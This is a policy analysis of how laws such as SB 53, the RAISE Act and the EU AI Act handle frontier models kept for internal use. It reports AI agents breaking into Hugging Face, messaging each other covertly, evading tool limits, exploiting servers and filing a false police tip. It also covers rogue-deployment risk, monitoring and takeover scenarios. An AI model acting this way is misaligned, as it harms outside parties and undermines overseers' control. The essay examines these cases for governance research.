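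In the EU, it is harder for regulators to get information about an unreleased model, even from a famous company. If the Commission asked about an internal model, the developer could reply that the AI Act does not apply because it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to any product. To prove otherwise, the Commission would need to know how staff use the model, which is the information it had asked for.

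One solution is to make developers report without being asked. The EU does this by requiring them to notify the Commission of a large training run, at least for models meant for the European market. The American state laws require incident reports and summaries of the risk from internal use, and the value of both depends on what the developer has to put in them.

### Confidential summaries

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires them to include the test results, methods or incident logs behind their conclusions. If a summary reports a low risk that a model will evade monitoring, the office cannot tell whether the developer ran 20 tests or 20,000, how many the model failed, or whether staff have since moved to a newer version. Kwon and Casper point out that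 neither law provides a way to check.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements should discourage outright lies, but without the underlying data it would be hard to prove that a summary is misleading. Illinois's compulsory audits may help from 2028.

The public learns even less. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, only officials with a specific need to know may read reports about internal use, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the reports about internal use. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help attackers, but it also prevents independent researchers from correcting mistakes in the reports.

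*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a think-tank study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the idea behind SB 53 is to trust companies and then verify what they report. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

The study appeared in November, ten months after the law took effect, and suggests that the checking is the less developed half. Ziosi and the other contributors recommend that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic matters, including how detailed a company's framework should be and how officials should prioritise incident information, as choices the state makes at the start of implementation. Two contributors have since moved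 to organisations that those choices directly affect, one to the Office of Emergency Services and the other to Anthropic.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency alone is not enough. California may be moving toward that view. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the state used a September executive order to ask its agencies for advice on independent verification and wider incident reporting. The state also announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

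### Incident reports

California's reporting form for critical safety incidents must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It must also ask whether the event was associated with internal use, and the answer could alert officials to a model they did not know about. But the law does not specifically require the form to ask for the model's name, its abilities, or what staff normally use it for.

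Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office has to review only the reports from developers. Starting in 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover the summaries of internal-use risk.

Incident reports also arrive only after something has gone wrong. An official may learn that a model escaped its controls without having seen how the company used it beforehand, when there was still time to act. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes months to notice one can still meet it.

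### How Anthropic found its own incidents

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that such delays are a real problem. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and found incidents going back to April, according to Anthropic.

That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests in which the model also had internet access. Staff found those tests in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system in January, a fourth break-in that had gone undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts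 and found nothing else as serious.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that:

- ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
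- used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Philadelphia's police department publicly identified itself as the recipient of one of the forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on 18 July through a form on the department's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. It was working through a test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website's records showed the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

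CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after its model submitted the false tip. The company itself took more than two months to find out, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The harm was small, but the case is a good test of what outsiders can see. Although the tip was in the website's own records, the police did not know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them. The event falls well short of a critical safety incident under SB 53, so that law's mandatory reporting would probably have missed what Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal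 evaluations. But outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases other developers have failed to notice or have decided not to publish.

### Voluntary reports on unreleased models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. Because the risk reports are not timed to releases, they could in principle cover a model that the company never releases. Anthropic has already described in detail a model that most people cannot use, in the Mythos Preview system card.

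Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers write a system card before they use a highly advanced model internally, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. This would tell officials the model's name, abilities and safeguards when that information is most useful. As a voluntary measure, though, it would depend on the developer's goodwill, and a company withholding a model to avoid a public report would have little reason to write a system card.

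Some developers have also let outside groups review how they monitor their models internally, which again requires the developer's consent.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can reveal what a company would rather keep quiet. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to give monthly updates on any investigation. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that late amendments narrowed, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day and sees it misbehave may have no protection. Kwon and Casper add that the RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions, and that even a protected employee has to recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and risk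 their career by reporting it.

A dispute at OpenAI shows that contact with outsiders can be sensitive. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

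Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that all three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

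OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A developer has legitimate secrets to protect, and hiring an outside evaluator does not entitle every employee to share everything with that evaluator.

It is unclear from public evidence who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. The researchers say they fear a chilling effect, which is possible under either account. Employees who don't know exactly what the company prohibits may avoid even conversations it would allow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

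SB 53 might not have helped even if Korbak's account is correct, because an ordinary exchange with a contractor about an incident the company has already disclosed is not clearly a report of a serious danger. Yet evaluators learn about unreleased models largely through such exchanges.

### What release leaves hidden

One objection is that outsiders know little about a developer's internal use of its models even when it releases them. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments", even though the leading developers were releasing models regularly at the time. The false police tip also supports the objection, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on general sale, but its release gave outsiders no information about the test that Anthropic was running with it.

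Customers can find out how well a released model writes code, but not how many copies the developer runs for its own research, whether staff use a version that never refuses, or what the model is allowed to change without a person's approval. Withholding a model does not make these facts any less visible, because release would not reveal them.

When a developer withholds a model, outsiders lose important knowledge of its abilities. If independent tests show that a public model cannot carry out a week-long research project, the developer is probably not relying on that model for such projects either. This inference works only while the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model inside a developer and the best one the public can use, is small. A developer's latest public model is a fair guide to what its staff have if it releases models after six weeks, but may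 be a poor one if it has held back its best model for a year.

When developers release a model, they also tend to publish a belated account of its internal use, as in the system cards for Astra and Mythos Preview. A developer that never releases a model has no launch at which to publish one.

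## How much risk would move into internal use

A developer's staff use a frontier model whether or not the public can buy it, so withholding the model can raise or lower the risk from internal use but doesn't create it. Withholding also prevents customers from misusing the model. A rule that leads a developer to withhold a model therefore increases total risk only if it adds more risk from internal use than it removes by preventing customer misuse.

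### The change in risk

As with the developer's payoff, invented numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Four quantities matter:

- m is the number of extra months for which the rule keeps the model internal.
- h0 is the monthly risk of serious harm from internal use if the public also has the model.
- h1 is the monthly risk from internal use if the public does not have it.
- u is the monthly risk of serious harm from public misuse.

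If the developer releases the model at once, the risk over those months is m(h0 + u). If the rule keeps the model internal, the risk is m × h1. The net change is m(h1 − h0 − u).

Suppose the rule adds two months, and the monthly risks are 0.10% for h0, 0.13% for h1 and 0.05% for u. Withholding the model raises the monthly risk from internal use by 0.03 percentage points but removes 0.05 points of misuse risk, so total risk falls by 0.04 points over the two months. If h1 is 0.20% instead, total risk rises by 0.10 points. The two effects cancel out when h1 is 0.15%, which makes internal use 50% riskier than it would have been after release.

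If the monthly risks are constant, a longer delay makes the change in risk bigger but can't turn a decrease into an increase. Under current law m is probably small, because complying costs little compared with a frontier model's revenue and SB 53 has no waiting period.

The value of u depends on what else attackers can use. If a rival sells a similar model, withholding this one prevents less misuse. With u at 0.02% and h1 at 0.13%, total risk rises by 0.02 percentage points.

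The formula's most serious omission is the effect on later models. Suppose customers would have reported a flaw, but the developer withholds the model, misses the flaw and passes it on to the next model. If this raises the chance of a later catastrophe by 0.05 points, it outweighs the 0.04-point reduction in the first example. But release can also raise later risk, because rivals can use the model to build dangerous models sooner.

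The formula also treats all serious harms as equally bad, although a company losing control of its models could be far worse than a cyberattack by a customer. It also ignores the benefits of release, such as helping defenders repair software.

### Why internal use could become riskier

Developers accept that h0 is above zero. Google DeepMind (2025) already required a safety case, a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before launching models with certain dangerous capabilities. It then extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models with advanced machine learning research abilities. For a release rule, though, it matters whether withholding a model pushes the internal risk above h0, which could happen in four ways.

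Safeguards on internal use may be weaker when a model is withheld. A company that sells a model has to build filters and monitoring for customers, and can then apply them to its own staff. It has less reason to build them for a model it will never sell. Customers may also report that a model deletes files or ignores instructions, which gives the developer a reason to narrow what the same model may do internally. Without those reports, staff may leave it with wider permissions. However, a developer can also tighten its controls while it withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and h1 may then be no higher than h0.

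Research automation, the use of AI models to design, train and test new ones, may pass a model's errors to its successors. A model doing this work may write the training code, generate the data and grade the answers. If it has learned to cheat on tests, it may build tests that reward cheating, and the next model may learn the same habit. This can also happen with a released model, but withholding gives the developer fewer chances to hear about the problem before using the model to build the next one. Withholding may also let the model do more research, since chips that would have served customers can run experiments.

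Withholding a model may concentrate power. If the model is much better than anything on sale at hacking, persuasion or research, the few people who control it have an advantage over competitors, courts and governments. Release reduces that advantage by giving others the same tools. The risk depends on how far ahead the model is, so a month of exclusive use matters little when rivals have something similar.

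Withholding models may leave the public less prepared for later ones. People learn what a model can do mainly by using it, and companies, schools and security teams adapt as they learn. If a developer withholds several models in a row and then releases a much stronger one, these groups have to adapt all at once. Most of this harm would come after the internal-only period, so it is among the later effects that the formula leaves out.

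No one has measured a monthly probability for any of these mechanisms. METR, which had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has come closest to examining the risk inside companies directly. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside these four companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning they would keep running without anyone knowing, and may have been motivated to do so. That is a good reason to take h0 seriously, but it doesn't show how much higher h1 would be, because these companies were also releasing models.

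### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest evidence that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release drove most of the activity.

OpenAI began training that model and several others in May and June. During training, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the environments. One team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant, and OpenAI resumed testing hacking ability after fixing the immediate fault.

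Those tests included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers outside the test environment. They shared what they found, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

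The model was running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests involved in the break-in. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

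The incident supports the concern that internal safeguards are weaker, but it is weak evidence that withholding a model weakens them. OpenAI already had production safeguards and had not applied them to the tests. It would probably have run similar tests on a model it planned to sell, since developers test for hacking ability before release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to a model family that OpenAI released, also played a smaller part. The incident is therefore mostly evidence that h0 is above zero.

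It also reports OpenAI's finding that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. People were still running that process. A model designing the training and checking the results might have been less likely to flag the behaviour as a problem.

### The AI Futures argument

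The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is the source of a more general argument against withholding. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on its notes blog, recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The recommendation is tentative, and the post describes itself as less polished than the group's usual work. It has four main premises:

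- A company will use a model capable of doing AI research by itself internally, and that model will build a more capable successor.
- The goals of the successor will depend on the goals of the model that built it.
- By the time the company is ready to release a model that could take over the world, it will probably be too late to stop it.
- Releasing earlier models helps society understand AI, spreads power more widely and gives outside researchers better tools for safety work.

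If all four are true, a safety check just before public release comes too late. By then, another model has already determined the successor's goals, and delaying earlier releases has left the public less able to respond. The same reasoning applies whether the risk is that a small group in charge of the model seizes power or that the model itself does so because it has goals nobody intended.

*AI 2027* illustrates the sequence with a scenario in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Its descendant kills humanity in 2030, years after the chance to prevent this has passed. The scenario explains the argument well, but it isn't evidence that events would happen in that order.

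The argument depends mostly on the premise about inherited goals, and the strength of that premise depends on how much of the research people still do. If researchers choose the training data, read the results and can start again, they also influence the successor's goals. They lose that influence as the model takes over more of the work. The post doesn't regard Claude Mythos Preview as a significant risk of global catastrophe, so its case that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training is based much more on the benefits of release than on a danger of takeover.

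To support the premise that release is too late, the post considers a company that refuses to release a dangerous model until it is safe. It gives four reasons why this would probably fail: the model might appear safe in tests, it might outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, competition and the model's usefulness would create pressure to release it, and it might escape or be stolen. The first two reasons assume a model that is already far more capable than people in some areas. Pressure to release and theft don't need that assumption, and developers already face both.

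#### Misuse

An obvious objection to release is that it gives dangerous abilities to criminals and terrorists. The post accepts that delaying the release of the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because release also lets more people defend against attacks and shows which risks are real. It adds that the effect may differ between fields. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biology requests obstructs defenders less than refusing dangerous cybersecurity requests.

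A developer could also try to keep its public releases permanently behind the frontier, so that defenders always had better tools than attackers. According to the post, this would be expensive and need great discipline, and if that discipline failed, the sudden jump in what the public can use would be dangerous. Partner-only access is a less extreme version of the same approach, but the post guesses that it loses most of the benefits of a public release.

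The reply is reasonable for cyberattacks but less convincing for biological weapons. A single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, and learning from it would not make up for the harm. For biological weapons, u in the formula could therefore be large enough to outweigh any plausible increase in h1.

#### Rivals' research

The post calls faster AI research by others "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Rivals can use a released model to automate their own work or train their models on its answers. Dangerous models would then arrive sooner, and a careful developer would have a smaller lead to use for safety work. The post argues that the benefits of release probably outweigh this, and that a developer might block customers from using the model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

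Such blocks would have to distinguish frontier research from ordinary programming, though the two are often the same work. They also weaken the case for release a little, because outside safety researchers may need the same abilities. The strength of the objection depends partly on which developer is withholding the model, because a lead is useful for safety only if the developer that has it is willing to slow down.

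#### Delay as a step towards slower development

People who want AI development to slow down might support release rules even if the rules do some harm at first, because a government that can delay releases may later learn to delay training or internal use. The post calls this "very possible" and says only that people who support release delays for this reason should admit it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group itself proposed in July 2026 to slow research so that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, does not arrive until 2040.

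Release rules could also make further regulation less likely. If developers respond by keeping their best models internal, lawmakers will see fewer of the abilities that might persuade them to act. Which effect is larger depends on whether the first rule gives officials any authority over internal use, and the post offers no evidence on this beyond saying that the details matter.

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, models the best time to develop superintelligence from the point of view of people's own interests, including their risk of dying without it. For many of the values he tries, the best strategy is to reach human-level general AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This appears to conflict with the post, and it does if the developer keeps using the model for research during the pause, because the post considers that period the most dangerous. The two positions are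 much closer if internal research stops as well. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The post lists the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that have delayed release or could do so. It says, with the caveat of being "far from confident", that they may do more harm than good overall. That worry is probably too strong for the state laws, which add little delay and impose some duties on internal use. It applies better to a rule that makes a developer wait several months for permission to sell a model it is already using.

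### Slow progress and a fast takeoff

How much a delay in release matters depends on how much AI improves in the meantime. After four months of slow progress, internal models may be only slightly more capable than public ones. In a fast takeoff, where AI speeds up its own development, they could be far more capable after the same four months.

Claude Mythos Preview gives the best-dated estimate of the lag for a single model. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the model was still unreleased four months after Anthropic's staff began using it. The lag was 15 weeks if it is counted to the public release of the newer Fable 5 on 9 June. Both counts may understate the gap between internal and public models, because Anthropic's staff could have had a stronger model by June.

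How much capability a given number of months adds depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The pace seems to have increased again at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

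| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Earlier progress that a four-month delay spans |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months |
| 1.3 times (METR's lower figure) | About 5 months |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 8 months |
| 3 times (METR's higher figure) | 12 months |
| 10 times (a hypothetical fast takeoff) | 40 months |

Forty months is longer than the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. At that pace, a developer that withheld its models for four months could have an internal model whose capabilities outsiders would find very hard to imagine from the public version.

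A fast takeoff also changes the formula, because the monthly risks no longer stay constant. Suppose internal risk starts at the values used earlier, 0.10% a month if the model is released and 0.13% if it is withheld, and u is 0.05%. If these risks stay constant, withholding the model for three months lowers total risk by 0.06 percentage points. But suppose both internal risks double every month as the model helps to build stronger successors, while u stays the same. Withholding then lowers risk by 0.02 points in the first month, but raises it by 0.01 in the second and 0.07 in the third. Over the three months, total risk rises by 0.06 points.

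In this example, a short delay still helps but a longer one does harm, which cannot happen when the monthly risks are constant. The result depends on the invented 30%. If withholding does not affect internal risk, faster growth does not change the comparison, however dangerous internal use becomes.

### How far research automation has come

Observers disagree about whether developers are approaching a fast takeoff. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes two views of AI's growing role in research. Some see it as evidence that full automation is coming, with a rapid rise in capabilities and less human control. Others consider it an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views.

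*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, a skill AI researchers call research taste. Each model worked on eight AI research problems. It chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every test, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. The researchers also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

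Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human attempt with less than half the computing, making it 2.3 times as efficient as the expert level (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A model four months ahead would be about 2.5 times as efficient at the recent rate, or about 1.2 times at the earlier one.

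The final results improved much more slowly. Without adjusting for how much computing the models used, their scores relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models also succeeded without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods.

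The problems were also tidier than real research, since each used a single GPU and could be scored quickly and reliably. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving.

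These limits matter because forecasts of a fast takeoff are very sensitive to research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, better taste alone made research speed up faster and faster in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. In a separate economic model, the improvement sustains itself across most of the plausible range if AI directs all the research, but much less easily if a third of research spending still goes to people.

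Google DeepMind's own statements differ on how much AI is contributing to its progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

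The statements conflict less than they seem to. The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors, so people could still be involved. Automating one component may not speed up the whole process much if the next step has to wait for computing power or a human decision. A company also has a reason to sound cautious in a safety report and ambitious in an interview. The October report is better evidence of Google's overall pace at the time because it assessed that directly.

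Anthropic reports a larger effect. Its *When AI builds itself* says that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work, though no system can yet design its own successor without people. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration it found at Anthropic, but this judgement is substantially uncertain. Readers can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's estimate of the increase in pace fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

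Even METR's main estimate is far from the fast takeoff in the table. But research can speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it, and METR (2026) said Anthropic had overlooked this possibility in its February risk report. If research moved twice as fast as before, a rule that kept a model internal for an extra three months would leave the public behind by about six months of progress at the earlier pace, even with people still directing the research.

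## Rules that do not wait for release

Lawmakers could make a developer's duties begin before release, for example when the company reaches a certain size, trains a large enough model, or starts using the model internally. Each trigger works only if the developer would owe the duty even if it never released the model. Every duty in a law has to meet this test, because a law can cover a company regardless of release and still postpone its most important requirement until release. California's SB 53 does this on a small scale by not requiring a transparency report until the developer releases the model.

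### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The 2025 federal bill has a more serious version of the same flaw, because its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would apply only after the model left the developer's custody.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and gives it to its researchers. In March the Department of Energy asks for the weights, as the bill allows, and the developer refuses. The refusal might bring other penalties, but the ban would only stop the company from supplying the model to outsiders. Its researchers could keep using the model to build the next one.

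The ban is therefore a serious threat only to a company that wants to sell its model. It also gives a developer that expects to break the rules a reason to keep its model internal. Lawmakers could extend the ban to internal use in a single sentence, but they would then have to define internal use and let officials interrupt a company's research.

### The developer's size or spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company that withheld a model would still be covered, because withholding it does not reduce what the company spent on research.

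Supporters of regulating companies rather than models give several reasons. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so a legislator without technical training can keep track of them. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets regulators focus their limited time on the developers that matter most. Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. If it uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the other systems and people involved.

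Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. US law therefore regulates many financial companies as whole companies, and drugs mostly one product at a time. A frontier model that engineers retrain every day is more like a bank's product than a drug.

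Their most useful suggestion for withheld models is to require developers to disclose at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or deploying. Developers would also disclose big decisions between reports. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model or a release, because reports would be due on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not the company had launched anything.

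An obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to split the company. Two firms that spend $600 million each are both below $1 billion, even if the same people control them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier companies that an attempt to split one would be easy to notice. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, counts affiliates together to prevent this kind of avoidance. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company's lawyers would look for mistakes like it.

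Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that spending thresholds will miss dangerous models. If cheaper models behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a law limited to the biggest spenders would not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for those models, though they think the largest developers would still need their own rules. This objection is less serious for withheld models, because the models most worth keeping for research are usually the strongest, and for now these come from companies that spend billions.

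A better objection is that an entity-based law determines which companies it covers but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave those duties open, listing possibilities from basic disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. For a model that stays internal, the duties matter more than the threshold for coverage, because Congress could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion and still require nothing of them until release.

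A revenue threshold, unlike a spending threshold, depends partly on release, because companies earn revenue by selling things. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. A new laboratory with no sales would avoid most of SB 53's duties, but the draft bill would not cover it at all, however much it spent.

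A spending threshold places no burden on most researchers, since no university department spends $1 billion a year on AI. Within a covered company, it may also burden harmless work, because the company's duties do not depend on which model a team is using.

### Training compute

A compute threshold applies when a developer starts or completes a training run above a certain size. The state laws already use this trigger. It also passes the test, because keeping a model internal does not change how much computing power the developer used to train it.

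Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 together with o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that month, had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Models of this type also improve when they have more computing power to think about a question. A training threshold counts neither that computing power nor the combined effect of hundreds of small models working together.

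Compute is also hard to measure. The rules have to specify whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier snapshot. They also have to cover models that keep learning while people use them, and computing power used to generate training data. Companies have an incentive to interpret such details in ways that keep their models just below the threshold. If officials respond by auditing training records, both sides may spend a lot of time on accounting that does little for safety.

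Research automation makes this worse. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps it internal, and uses it to find a more efficient design. The developer then trains a stronger successor with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. A law based only on each model's training compute would cover the first model but not the second, even though the second is more capable. A law that covers any developer that has trained a model above the threshold would still cover the company, but duties tied to individual frontier models would not apply to the successor.

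A law could let officials lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act only lets them raise it. Raising it helps with the opposite problem, which is that a fixed threshold covers more and more research far from the frontier as computing gets cheaper.

### Measured capability

A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Within six months, the agencies would publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that reached a high level would need the matching safeguards even if only the developer's staff used it.

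Duties triggered by a bad test result most closely match the danger they address, but they may lead a developer to skip the test or run it carelessly. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "quite perverse", especially while the public depends on developers to investigate their own models. They add that researchers still disagree about how to measure some dangerous properties, and that these properties are hardest to assess during training, when they are most likely to appear.

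The framework would put independent examiners inside the companies, so that the developer does not decide whether to test. This would help, but a capability trigger can't easily determine when testing begins, though it can determine how strict the safeguards should be. So the law would still need some other reason to send the examiners in, such as the company's spending or the size of a training run.

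Rules triggered by a model's capabilities can also obstruct safety research. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive or write malicious code so they can study the behaviour and learn to remove it, and such a model might reach a high hazard level as a result. Lawmakers could exempt small models in sealed-off environments, but a company might then describe a larger, more useful model as a safety experiment.

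### The start of significant internal use

The most direct approach is to start the duty when a developer's staff begin to rely on a model. The developer cannot avoid such a duty by withholding the model, but it can dispute when reliance began. State law already allows this kind of dispute because it does not define the word "extensively".

A precise threshold would leave less to dispute. For example, the duty might start when a model uses more than 1% of the developer's computing power in any week, or when it gains permission to change training code without a person's approval. If ten researchers at a company with 100,000 GPUs used the model to run experiments on 1,500 of them, they would exceed the first threshold, even if hardly anyone else there had access to the model.

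Developers could still get around the rule. They could spread the work over several versions, each below 1%, unless the law counted related versions together. They could describe months of useful work as testing, which is hard to disprove when a model's ordinary job is to run experiments. They could also move the work to an office in another country. A law that covered everything the company controlled, wherever its staff worked, would make that harder, unless the company also moved its headquarters.

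How much a rule hinders legitimate research depends on what it requires. If officials had to approve every version before staff used it, and approval took two weeks, a team that retrained its model every week would never be allowed to use the current one. Telling officials that a model is in use and sending them a risk assessment would take much less time. Significant internal use is therefore a better trigger for notification than for approval, at least for models that have not shown a serious danger.

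### Release before use in research

The AI Futures Project advises developers not to delay public release unless they also slow internal use. This suggests a stricter rule, under which a developer could not use a model for AI research until the public could use it too.

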